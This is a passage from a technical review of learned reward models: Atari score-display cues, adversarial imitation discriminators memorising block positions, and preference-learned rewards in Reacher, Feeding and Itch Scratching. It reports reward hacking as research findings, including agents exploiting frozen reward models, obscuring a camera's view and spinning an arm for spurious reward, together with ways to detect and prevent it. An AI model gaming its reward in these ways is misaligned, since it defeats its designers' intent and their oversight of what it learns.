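Michaud and colleagues shrank each frame to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels and stacked the four latest frames, so one observation contained 28,224 numbers. The stack shows which way a ball is moving and whether a number on the screen has just changed, which a single frame doesn't. The reward model was a convolutional network, a kind of neural network that slides small filters over an image to detect local patterns. Its only input was the observation after each move, $s'$, and they again fitted it by regression.

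### Blurring one region at a time

Michaud and colleagues replaced gradient maps with occlusion maps because a ball or a digit covers several pixels. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues had developed the occlusion method to study policies.

The method starts with a frame $x$ and a blurred copy of it, $A(x)$, in which each pixel is a weighted average of its neighbours. It then picks a location $(i,j)$ and mixes the two pictures:

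$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot A(x).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask $M$ is largest at the chosen location and fades to almost nothing about 15 pixels away, so $x'$ is the original frame with one smudge. The reward model evaluates both versions, and the importance of the location is half the squared change in its output:

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\hat r(x) - \hat r(x')\big)^2.$$

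Suppose the model predicts 0.9 for the original frame. If smudging one region lowers the prediction to 0.3 and smudging another lowers it to 0.8, the regions score 0.18 and 0.005. The first change is six times as large as the second, but squaring makes the first region 36 times as bright on the map. Several weaker influences can therefore be hard to see on a map with a single bright spot.

Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at points five pixels apart, enlarged the grid of results to the size of the frame, and overlaid it as a heat map. On an 84 by 84 frame, this spacing takes 289 evaluations instead of the 7,056 needed to test every pixel.

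They chose blurring because painting a grey square over a region adds a new colour and new edges, and the network may respond to those. Blurring a small ball mostly removes information about its exact position, but blurring can still add something. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) reports that some agents mistook the blurred patch for the target they were supposed to find, so the researchers filled the region from an average image instead. Blurring also leaves a patch of uniform colour unchanged, so the map cannot show that a model depends on such a patch.

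### The score in Seaquest and the ball in Breakout

In Breakout, the ball was usually the most salient part of the picture. The ball is a sensible feature to use, because the reward must be 0 when it is far from the bricks, and a point is likely when it is close to them and moving towards them. Earlier maps in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) also showed a learned Breakout reward that depended on objects in play, mostly the remaining bricks, with some weight on the ball and paddle.

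In Seaquest, the most consistently salient region was the score display.

Both games show a score, and Michaud and colleagues trained both reward models in the same way. They traced the difference to timing. Seaquest updates the score display in the same step that earns the reward, so the new digits are already in $s'$. The Seaquest model can therefore predict the reward by detecting whether the score pixels have changed across the stacked frames, without recognising any digits. Breakout updates the display one step later, so the change appears too late for its model to use in predicting that reward.

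The score display, like the brake light on the dashboard, is an effect of the event the model is supposed to recognise, and testing on held-out frames would not reveal that the model relies on it. Michaud and colleagues object that the display makes the task too easy. Few tasks outside video games have a visible counter that goes up whenever somebody does well, so a method that learns Atari rewards from the display may be of little use elsewhere.

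To test the maps, they removed the score from the frames without retraining the reward models. The Breakout model still predicted 0 and 1 at the right times, but the Seaquest model's predictions became far noisier. Neither model had seen a frame without a score before, so Breakout serves as a control, showing that an unfamiliar blank area was not enough by itself to disrupt a reward model's predictions.

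Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score display whenever researchers test reward learning on Atari. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues had already done so in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), replacing the display with a black background so that the network could not infer the reward from it. *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023) reports that Atari reward models often focus mainly on the score, and masks the score pixels both when training the reward model and when using it.

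The score has to be masked in the same way in the demonstrations and in the agent's own frames. Ibarz and colleagues discovered by accident that a small misalignment between the two black patches reduced the agent's score to zero in games where it relied heavily on demonstrations. Hiding the score also doesn't teach the reward model which cues to use instead. In their Seaquest runs, comparisons between clips failed to capture how many more points the game awards for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting enemies. The agent scored about 500, while one trained on the true reward scored 12,400. However, the second agent received that reward at every step, whereas the comparisons covered less than 1% of the first agent's play.

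### Training agents on the two rewards

Michaud and colleagues also trained agents for 10 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, both with and without the score on the screen. The learned rewards always came from recordings that showed the score. The table shows returns on the true reward, and its last column divides the second return by the first.

| Environment | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Ratio |
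|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 0.39 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 0.35 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746 | 712 | 0.41 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 0.58 |

The ratios don't support blaming the score display for the poor Seaquest policies. With the score shown, the Seaquest reward model could use the cue it relied on most and the Breakout model was using the ball, yet agents trained on the two rewards fell short by almost the same proportion. If losing the score had ruined the Seaquest reward, the ratio should have dropped when the score was removed, but it rose from 0.41 to 0.58. Breakout's ratio fell, although its reward model's predictions had not changed.

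Removing the score also reduced the returns of agents trained on the true reward, by 28% in Breakout and 47% in Seaquest. The true reward doesn't depend on what the screen shows, so the policies may have been using the display, or the runs may have varied. Michaud and colleagues give one number for each condition, without repeated runs or error bars, so there is no way to tell which.

The drop from 712 to 540 in Seaquest has the same problem, because removing the score changed the input of both the reward model and the policy. A cleaner experiment would hide the score from the reward model but not from the policy, and would repeat each run several times. Michaud and colleagues call the two Seaquest results for the learned reward somewhat comparable, and take this as another case in which a reward's outputs changed a great deal but it could still train a better-than-random policy.

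### What an agent would need to exploit the display

No agent in these experiments exploited the score display, and it is hard to see how one could in ordinary Seaquest. The agent can only move the submarine and fire, and the way to change the digits is to score points, which is what the designer wanted. To exploit the cue, an agent would need to change those pixels without scoring, perhaps by triggering a bug that corrupts the display or moving an object in front of the digits. It would also have to discover this during training, and doing it would have to yield more reward than playing the game.

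When a new game begins, the score returns to zero, so the digits change without anyone scoring. If the frame stack ran across the restart, a reward model that only detects changes in the digits might reward the agent for losing. Ibarz and colleagues did join successive games into one continuous episode, but they had already blacked out the score. Even with the score visible, one false reward per game would be worth less than the points the agent gives up by losing early.

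Ibarz and colleagues did find agents exploiting learned rewards in other ways. They trained reward models for nine Atari games from expert demonstrations and comparisons between clips of 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds. In most runs, a program compared the clips using the true score. They normally updated the reward model after every 100,000 steps of play, using new comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour. To check the quality of the finished models, they froze the one from the most successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

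With the frozen reward model, the agent did not do significantly better than under the normal procedure in any game, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. As training went on, the frozen model's predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. This is reward hacking as defined earlier, and it is visible because Ibarz and colleagues plotted both returns. Michaud and colleagues report only the true return, so readers cannot tell from their table whether an agent exploited the reward or learned poorly.

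Ibarz and colleagues attribute the loopholes partly to timing. The learned and true rewards generally agreed well over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25. A comparison constrains only the total reward of a clip, so a model can fit it while giving reward somewhat too early. If the reward arrives when the character is about to pick up a key, an expert who picks up the key collects the reward once, but an agent could collect it repeatedly by approaching the key and backing away.

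Under the normal procedure, such behaviour soon appears in the clips selected for comparison, and the annotator marks it down. Ibarz and colleagues saw the true score drop temporarily while the learned reward rose, especially when labels were noisy, but hacking persisted only when the feedback had stopped. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a frozen reward model was good enough where it already captured the true reward, but it led to reward hacking and a collapse in performance in a test environment called Absent Supervisor.

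Continued feedback helps only if the people giving it want what the designer wants. When human annotators replaced the program in Pong and Breakout, they prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent therefore sometimes benefited from dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. More comparisons from the same annotators would presumably have reinforced this.

### Doubts about saliency maps

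The Seaquest finding started with a heat map, and some heat maps look convincing but depend little on the network they are supposed to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used image classifiers to develop two tests for this problem. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the map each time. In the second, they compared maps from a network trained on shuffled labels with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change in both tests.

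Plain gradients passed the randomization tests. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs neither training data nor a model. Michaud and colleagues cite these tests in support of gradient maps, but the tests did not cover maps made by blurring.

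Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, later ran the random-weight test on the blur method, with agents trained on four games. The maps depended only weakly on the network's output layer. Huber and colleagues traced this to the method's formula for policies, which combines the changes in the outputs for all actions. The dependence became much stronger when they counted only the action the agent chose. A reward model has a single output, so this fault should not affect the Seaquest map.

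Their other test is less reassuring. They hid a whole frame, uncovered its pixels in the order the map ranked them, and measured how quickly the agent's estimate of the state's value recovered. The blur maps beat randomly generated maps in all four games when the cover was black. When the cover was random noise, the blur maps did slightly worse than the randomly generated ones in two games, Pac-Man (0.75 against 0.85) and Frostbite (0.83 against 0.88), although results varied between frames by more than these gaps. The parts of a frame that a map picks out evidently depend on how its maker removes information.

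A saliency map can also be faithful to the network and still mislead the person looking at it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about Atari agents that relied on saliency maps. Only three of those claims came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses based on saliency maps by changing the game state in versions of Breakout and Amidar that let them move objects and rewrite the score.

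One hypothesis was that Breakout agents aim at tunnels through the wall, because tunnels appear bright on the saliency map. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel's salience fell in some positions and rose in others, so it depended at least partly on location. Another hypothesis was that an Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies, because these looked brighter on the map. But over 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance had no consistent relation to its salience, and moving the enemies had almost no effect.

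The remaining test is the closest to Seaquest. In Amidar, where the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, fixed it or made it count down. All four changes altered how much reward the agent earned, typically because it died early, so the display did affect its play. This makes it more plausible that Michaud and colleagues' policies had also been using the score. But the score's salience changed over time in almost the same way whether the agent played well or badly, so the saliency map identified the score as important without showing how it affected play.

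Three hypotheses in two games are a small sample, and there is evidence on the other side. Greydanus and colleagues added a row of pixels at the top of the screen whose brightness revealed an expert's most likely action, then trained agents to predict what the expert would do. Control agents saw random values in the same place. They could not tell the two groups of agents apart by watching them play, but the maps showed a clear difference in all three games. When 31 students watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, 35.5% judged the control agent to have the more robust strategy, and this rose to 58.1% when the maps were added. Like the planted pixels, a score display is small, sharp and always in the same place, so Seaquest was a favourable case for the method.

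Michaud and colleagues largely avoid the mistake that Atrey and colleagues describe because, as in the gridworld, they check their interpretations of the maps with edited inputs. They also warn that their methods could create a false sense of security, because a map may not reveal a fault. In Seaquest they removed the score, which confirmed that the reward model depended on the display but did not confirm their explanation that the model only detects a change in the pixels. To test that explanation, someone could alter the digits in the newest frame when no point had been scored, which should push the prediction towards 1 if they are right. Holding the digits still while the submarine hits an enemy should push it towards 0.

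## Robot imitation rewards that memorise block positions

Michaud and colleagues fitted their Atari reward models once, to recordings with known rewards. A robot that learns from demonstrations has no known rewards, so adversarial imitation trains the reward model and the agent together. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the standard version, usually called GAIL. Its reward model is a network called the discriminator, and training alternates between the discriminator and the agent. Training has succeeded when the discriminator can no longer distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's.

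Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a humanoid walk. On the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. Robots that learn from camera images have had more trouble. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) traced much of this trouble to the discriminator's reliance on spurious cues.

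In their version the discriminator $D$ looks at a single observation $s$, mainly camera images, and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate that $s$ came from the expert. It trains on

$$\max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_E}[\log D(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_A}[\log(1-D(s))],$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $\pi_A$ the agent's. The agent's reward is

$$R(s) = -\log(1-D(s)).$$

An observation that scores 0.1 earns 0.11, one that scores 0.5 earns 0.69 and one that scores 0.9 earns 2.30. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite convention, in which a high $D$ means the agent.)

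### Why the cue takes over during training

At first the agent moves its arm aimlessly while the expert picks up the block, so a lifted block is a good sign of the expert. Once the agent can lift the block too, the discriminator, which is still trained to tell them apart, learns to use whatever differences remain.

The best possible discriminator gives an observation the score $p_E/(p_E+p_A)$, where $p_E$ and $p_A$ are how often the expert and the agent produce it. The reward is then $\log(1+p_E/p_A)$. Suppose the block is in the air in half of the expert's frames and 1% of the agent's, and nothing else differs. A frame with the block lifted gets a reward of $\log 51$, or 3.93, and a frame without gets 0.41. When the agent lifts the block as often as the expert, both get 0.69. Equal rewards do no harm at that point, because if the agent gets worse, lifted blocks again become a sign of the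 expert and get a higher reward.

If a cue appears in every expert frame and no agent frame, $p_E$ is 0 for anything the agent does, so the reward is 0 whether or not it lifts the block. The reward stays at 0 if the agent gets worse, which gives it no reason to recover. Żołna and colleagues note that this is a bigger problem for robots than for image generators, which also train against a discriminator. An image generator controls every pixel and can remove any cue that distinguishes its images from real ones, but a robot can't change the overall brightness or where the objects were when the episode began.

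### Two irrelevant blocks and a dark gripper

In the main experiments, a simulated Sawyer robot arm had to lift a red block while two cameras viewed the scene. People recorded 100 demonstrations by controlling the arm by hand. The true reward was 1 for every step on which the task was solved, so the maximum for a 200-step episode was 200. Żołna and colleagues used this reward only for evaluation. In a harder version, they added a blue block and a green block that were irrelevant to the task.

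"Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning" compares its method, TRAIL, with a strengthened GAIL that also cuts agent episodes short, as described below. The table gives the approximate best return in the first 12 hours of training, averaged over runs. Data augmentation means randomly changing the images' brightness, contrast and cropping, among other things, while the discriminator trains.

| Task and training images | Strengthened GAIL | TRAIL |
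|---|---|---|
| Lift, augmented | 165 | 155 |
| Lift, not augmented | 115 | 165 |
| Lift with two extra blocks, augmented | 30 | 180 |
| Lift with two extra blocks, not augmented | 5 | 10 |

Adding two blocks that the arm never needed to touch cut the baseline's return from about 165 to about 30. The demonstrations and the agent's episodes had the same robot, lighting and objects, but the blocks started in different places each time. With only 100 demonstrations, the discriminator could memorise every demonstrated arrangement and treat any other as the agent's. TRAIL also needed augmentation, without which its return with the extra blocks was only about 10 (last row).

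Żołna and colleagues also deliberately added a cue by changing the gripper from light to dark in the demonstrations, to imitate the scratches and wear that change a real robot's appearance after the data were collected. The strengthened GAIL did worse at lifting, despite augmentation, while TRAIL did better than the human demonstrators. When they combined the dark gripper with the extra blocks, TRAIL took longer to learn but still succeeded, while GAIL made almost no progress.

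TRAIL reached the demonstrators' level on four tasks without planted cues (lifting, two kinds of stacking, and inserting one object into another), while plain GAIL failed. An agent trained on the true reward solved only lifting. A learned reward can be easier to learn from than the true one, because the true reward is 0 until the task is solved, whereas a good discriminator also rewards getting closer.

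### Three interventions instead of a saliency map

Żołna and colleagues inferred what the discriminator relied on by changing the training conditions or the data and observing the effect, without drawing saliency maps.

In one test, the agent's training episodes started from block positions taken from the demonstrations, so the distractor blocks' starting positions no longer identified the expert. The strengthened GAIL did much better, even though the evaluation still used ordinary random positions. The distractors were still in the way and in the picture, which rules out the explanation that they simply made the task harder to see or carry out.

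They also recorded 25 new demonstrations and ran the discriminators on them during training. The strengthened GAIL's scores for its training demonstrations approached 1, but it scored the new ones below 0.5, which means it classified them as the agent's. This rules out that it had learned to recognise competent lifting or a general human habit, such as jerky arm movements, because the new demonstrations would share both. TRAIL's discriminator gave similar scores to both sets.

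Held-out data exposes the memorised block positions because they don't recur in new demonstrations. It did not expose the cues in the earlier cases because the held-out data contained them too. It would also miss the gripper cue, since new demonstrations recorded with the dark gripper would still look like the expert's.

In the remaining test, Żołna and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an oracle that always gave expert frames a reward of 1 and agent frames 0, as a discriminator with a perfect cue would. The agent's training memory also contained the demonstrations, so it could still learn that some situations are valuable. The agent reached about half of TRAIL's return on plain lifting, but averaged less than 5 with the extra blocks. Inaccuracy in the discriminator therefore can't explain the poor reward, since even a discriminator that is always right can give a useless one.

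The oracle doesn't explain why the extra blocks made such a difference, since its rewards didn't depend on them. The network the agent uses to estimate future reward may also have recognised the demonstrations by their block positions. A counterfactual input would isolate the discriminator more cleanly than any of the three tests. For example, moving only the blue block in a demonstration frame would show directly how much the discriminator's score depends on that block.

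### An uninformative reward is not a hacked one

Unlike in reward hacking, the learned reward on the agent's frames falls along with the true reward, because the discriminator recognises the agent whatever it does. The agent can't repaint its gripper, so it has nothing to exploit. Someone comparing the two rewards to detect hacking would not see the usual gap.

The discriminator's accuracy is also an unreliable warning sign, because it should be high at the start of training, when the agent is still incompetent. Scoring held-out demonstrations is more useful, at least for memorised cues.

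Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, show both failures in similar simulated tasks. When they trained a reward model once on labelled recordings and kept it fixed, the agent learned to exploit the model's errors. In a lifting task, the model kept predicting high reward after the arm dropped the object, because the gripper was out of the camera's view. In a stacking task, the agent blocked the camera's view of every object. GAIL failed in the opposite way, because its discriminator overfitted and gave little reward for anything.

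Retraining explains much of the contrast. GAIL's discriminator is continually retrained on the agent's latest frames, labelled "agent", so a trick that earns high reward soon stops working. Continued human feedback similarly stopped the exploits that Ibarz and colleagues saw. This protection ends when training ends, and in the maze experiments of Gleave and colleagues, policies trained from scratch on the finished adversarial rewards performed poorly.

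The distinction is less clear for cues that the agent can affect. A robot arm could in principle push the blue block to where it was in a demonstration, though Żołna and colleagues report no such behaviour. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) suggests that spurious cues could lead to behaviour similar to reward hacking, but leaves establishing the link to future work.

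### How TRAIL removes the cue

TRAIL starts by collecting the first 10 frames of each demonstration and each agent episode, which contain no information about the task because the arm has not yet done anything useful. Żołna and colleagues call these the constraining sets. If the discriminator can tell the two sets apart, it must be using something irrelevant, such as the gripper's colour or the positions of the blocks.

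The discriminator then trains on two batches at once. Write $G(s_E,s_A)$ for the ordinary GAIL objective on a batch of expert and agent frames, and $\hat s_E,\hat s_A$ for a batch from the constraining sets. TRAIL maximises

$$G(s_E,s_A) - \mathbf{1}\!\left[\text{accuracy}(\hat s_E,\hat s_A)\ge \tfrac12\right] G(\hat s_E,\hat s_A).$$

The bracket is 1 if the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly and 0 otherwise. While it is 1, the minus sign reverses the loss on these frames, so training pushes the discriminator away from using whatever distinguishes the expert's early frames from the agent's. If it gives an early expert frame 0.9 and an early agent frame 0.1, $G$ for the pair is $2\log 0.9$, or $-0.21$. Moving both scores to 0.5 lowers $G$ to $-1.39$, which raises TRAIL's objective by 1.18.

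The reversed loss switches off when the discriminator's accuracy on early frames falls below 50%. Otherwise, training would push the discriminator to label every early expert frame as the agent's and every early agent frame as the expert's, and a discriminator that does this is still using the cue.

The remaining component, which the strengthened GAIL also had, is early stopping. It restarts the agent's episode once the discriminator's score has been above the episode's median so far for ten steps in a row. This keeps successful behaviour rare in the agent's data, so a lifted block still distinguishes the expert's data from the agent's. A fixed cut-off, such as 50 steps, could work very well after tuning, but no single number suited every task. Early stopping alone was not enough. The strengthened GAIL used it and reached a return of only 30, and early stopping failed completely on the insertion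 task.

Ordinary regularisation makes a network simpler or less sensitive to detail, but doesn't specify which details are irrelevant. The discriminator needs the red block's position to give a useful reward, so hiding all block positions would also remove information needed to judge the task. A consistent difference such as the gripper's colour may be easier to learn than lifting, and strong regularisation would then favour the colour cue. Żołna and colleagues tried spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change, but it still failed with the extra blocks.

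Training on altered images, known as augmentation, helps with cues that an engineer can vary at will. In *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (2024), the demonstrations and the agent's environment had different lighting. An earlier adversarial method with augmentation scored 65. The proposed method scored 895 using the same augmentation together with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give altered copies of one image similar representations. Lighting is easier to vary this way than block position, because changing an image's brightness doesn't move the blocks in it.

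With TRAIL, the designer doesn't need to list possible cues but has to know that the chosen frames contain no task information. Using 1 to 20 early frames worked well, and performance fell gradually with more. Frames from a random policy, run in both the expert's and the agent's setting, did about as well. Early frames would not reveal a cue that appears only later, such as a light that comes on halfway through each demonstration. Żołna and colleagues accept that suitable sets of frames may be difficult or impossible to build for some tasks.

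### Changing the labels or the data

Xu and Denil locate the fault in GAIL's labels. GAIL treats every agent frame as a negative example, which becomes wrong once some of the agent's attempts succeed. They treat the agent's frames as an unlabelled mixture in which a fraction $\eta$ are successes. Let $R_U$ be the average penalty for classifying the agent's frames as failures and $R_P$ the same penalty for the demonstrations. The part of $R_U$ that comes from real failures is

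$$R_U - \eta R_P,$$

because the demonstrations stand in for the agent's successes. The discriminator can then learn to separate success from failure although nobody has labelled the agent's attempts.

In lifting, this method came close to the expert's performance. Its discriminator kept recognising all the held-out demonstrations, while GAIL's recognised fewer and fewer as training continued. The method also beat GAIL when the irrelevant objects had different shapes in the demonstrations. But the best $\eta$ has to be found by trial, and Xu and Denil keep it fixed even though the true fraction rises as the agent improves. The method also specifies only how many agent frames should count as successes, so which ones count depends on what the network learns.

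*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) compared the two repairs in simulated tasks where the agent learned only from stored data. In a sliding task, general regularisation gave a return of 173, TRAIL's constraint 224 and the unlabelled-data method 214. In a banana-stacking task, the returns were 232, 178 and 257 in the same order, so TRAIL's constraint lowered the return there. The unlabelled-data method did best overall.

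Ovinnikov and Buhmann use variety in the data instead of early frames. If demonstrations come from several settings, a real sign of skill should predict the expert equally well in each, while a spurious cue may be strong in one and weak in another. They add a penalty from earlier work on invariant risk minimization. For the data from setting $e$, with ordinary loss $L^e$, the discriminator minimises

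$$L^e(D) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w}\, L^e(w\cdot D)\big|_{w=1} \right\rVert^2.$$

The number $w$ multiplies the discriminator's output and is fixed at 1. If the discriminator depends on a cue that is unusually reliable in one setting, a larger $w$ would reduce the loss there, so the loss's gradient with respect to $w$ is not zero and the penalty grows. To avoid the penalty in every setting, a single discriminator must use features that are equally reliable in all of them.

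Ovinnikov and Buhmann tested the penalty on a two-dimensional navigation task, with ten demonstrations that each passed through a different intermediate point. The penalised version beat the unpenalised one in 16 of 32 comparisons across two imitation methods, four penalty strengths and four training schedules. These results don't support their description of the benefit as consistent.

The results on four simulated walking and running robots are better. The penalty raised the average return in all 16 comparisons with unregularised training, for instance from 2163 to 4291 for a four-legged robot, though results often varied widely between runs. These tasks had no planted cue and no images, so the improvement could come from steadier training in general, and the results don't show that the penalty would make a discriminator ignore a misplaced block.

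### Real robots

All the experiments so far ran in simulation. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) ran policies learned by adversarial imitation on real robots, which tests the policy more than the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026) address differences like the gripper's colour without a discriminator. Their model translates the agent's images to look like the expert's videos and rewards the agent when the result is a likely continuation. Given only simulated expert videos, it produced meaningful rewards for recorded images of a real robot.

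Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, trained an adversarial reward from scratch on real robot arms. Their discriminator takes as input a compressed state from a world model, a network that learns to predict the result of each action, rather than the images themselves. In under 40 minutes, the robot learned to pick up and place an object with an 82% success rate, against 12% for an agent that copied the demonstrated actions directly. Adversarial imitation without the world model never succeeded on the real robots.

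The compressed state may filter out some irrelevant detail, but the position of a block that nobody moves is very easy to predict, so it could well remain in that state. The 82% average uses each run's best saved version. The final versions averaged 68%, and in a block-pushing task the rate fell from 100% to 62%. A discriminator that gradually switched to a spurious cue could cause such a decline, but so could other instabilities of adversarial training. Running the saved discriminators on new demonstrations, as Żołna and colleagues did in simulation, would help distinguish these explanations.

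## Preference-learned rewards that favour spinning and overshooting

Żołna and colleagues had to infer from indirect tests which part of a camera image their discriminator was using. The reward models that Tien and colleagues studied instead take a short list of numbers as input, such as the speed of a joint or the distance from a spoon to a mouth, so an experimenter can identify each cue exactly and remove it without changing the others.

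The true reward depends on some of these numbers, called causal features. It ignores the rest, called distractors, though they may correlate with the causal features in the data. Reward misidentification occurs when a learned reward passes its held-out test but trains a bad policy. It can happen because the model uses a distractor or because it uses a causal feature in the wrong way.

### High test accuracy and failed tasks

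The three main tasks ran in simulation. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Reacher's reward model received 13 numbers describing the joints' angles and angular velocities, the target's position, the offset between fingertip and target, and the torques. The true reward used only the offset and the torques.

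Tien and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward, then generated 324 runs by replacing varying fractions of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. They paired every run with every other, giving 52,326 pairs, and always marked the run with the higher true reward as preferred. They fitted a small neural network to these preferences with the Bradley-Terry model and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 new runs.

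They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The last two columns of the table show each policy's score under the learned reward.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned score of the first policy | Learned score of the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
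| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 | 16.6 | 10.3 |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher score to the policy that does the task badly, so a failure in policy training cannot explain the bad behaviour. There is also no reason to expect that further training on such a reward would make the policy do the task properly.

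HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, is an example of failed policy training. With the full dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward earned a true return of 1,237, against 3,447 for the policy trained on the true reward. But the learned reward also gave the first policy a lower score, 191 against 816, so it ranked the two policies correctly. HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input.

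More comparisons did not reliably help. In Reacher, the policy's true return fell from −13.3 with 780 comparisons to −42.7 with 52,326, although test accuracy rose from 0.939 to 0.966. A policy trained on the true reward earned −5.6.

### A spinning arm

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun it very fast. The reward model had correctly ranked a run with a folded arm below one that reached the target, but strongly preferred the folded arm once it was spinning.

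Tien and colleagues drew a gradient saliency map for each time step of a run, and beside it a map of how widely each feature varied during the run. The learned reward had a slight positive gradient with respect to the angular velocity of both joints. In the training data, states with high reward were slightly more likely to have high velocity, and the model had learned this correlation. The second map showed that the spinning arm's velocities covered a very large range.

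A linear reward with invented numbers shows how a slight gradient can decide the outcome. Let $d$ be the distance to the target and $v$ the joint's speed, and suppose the model has learned

$$\hat r = -10d + 0.1v.$$

In the training data $d$ runs from 0 to 0.4 and $v$ from 0 to 5, so distance can change the reward by 4 and speed by only 0.5. A good attempt with $d=0.05$ and $v=1$ gets −0.4, and a poor one with $d=0.35$ and $v=4$ gets −3.1. The model ranks this pair correctly, and would do the same for nearly all such pairs. But if the poor attempt speeds up at the same distance, its reward matches the good one's at $v=31$ and reaches 2.5 at $v=60$, more than a perfect reach gets at any speed in the data.

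The gradients show that, per unit, distance affects the learned reward a hundred times more than speed does. A feature's total effect also depends on how far the feature moves, which the agent controls. The map of feature ranges is therefore useful, but Tien and colleagues could draw it only after training the policy. Before training, an engineer could multiply each feature's gradient by the largest value the robot can physically reach.

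Besides its error on velocity, the model rewarded a larger vertical offset from the target and torque on one joint, both of which it should have penalised.

### A spoon behind the head

In Feeding, the true reward falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth. The learned reward used the signed difference between their positions along one axis instead of its absolute value. The spoon's position along that axis, $y$, is negative in front of the face and zero at the mouth.

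| Spoon position $y$ | True term, $-\lvert y\rvert$ | Learned term, $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front | −20 | −20 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind | −10 | +10 |

The two terms are identical in front of the face, where most of the recorded runs took place, but point in opposite directions behind it. The robot moved the spoon to the mouth and then on past the head. The saliency map showed a nearly constant positive gradient on this feature, whereas the gradient of a correct reward would turn negative as soon as the spoon passed the mouth. A person who knows the task could spot this error from the map without seeing any behaviour, provided the map includes positions behind the head.

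The scratching robot's reward had the same signed-distance fault. It also gave weight to the movements of two joints, so the robot turned the last part of its arm in circles near the itch.

### Distractors, noise, hidden features and network size

When Tien and colleagues removed the distractors from Reacher's input, the policy improved greatly. Performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors they left in. Removing the distractors also raised test accuracy slightly, so the data contained some evidence that the velocities were irrelevant.

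Removal did not help in Feeding because it deletes inputs such as the robot's joint angles and the direction of the person's head, while the main fault was in the offset between spoon and mouth. That offset has to stay in the input because the true reward depends on it. Runs that pass behind the head would provide counterexamples to the model's error, and an extra input that gives the absolute distance might also help.

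The results on Itch Scratching support using a better input. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target at a new point without pressing too hard, so it depends on several numbers at once. More data, a larger network, accurate labels and the removal of distractors all failed to produce a policy that could scratch. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added an input that recorded whether a scratch had just happened. However, an engineer who can compute that input has already written much of the reward by hand.

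Reward models trained on answers from two imperfect simulated users had test accuracy at least as high as with perfect labels, but produced far worse policies. One user chose between runs with the probabilities of the Bradley-Terry model instead of always picking the better one, which mislabelled only about 3% of pairs. The other skipped every pair in which both runs were poor. Validation accuracy was no better as a guide, since some models that scored 0.995 led to worse behaviour than others that scored 0.985.

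Hidden causal features were worse still. When the reward model could not observe how much food was on the spoon or in the mouth, Feeding success fell from 0.973 to 0.040. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy with the same limited view succeeded in 0.990 of attempts when it trained on the true reward, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward and not to do the task. (The 0.973 is far above the 0.603 in the main experiment. The settings evidently differed, possibly in the size of the reward network.)

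With the full dataset, performance on Feeding improved steadily as the reward network grew. In Reacher, performance first rose with network size and then fell below that of the smallest network. The EPIC distance to the true reward may explain the effects of both network size and label noise.

| Reward model | EPIC distance on the reward's training data | EPIC distance on states from policy training |
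|---|---|---|
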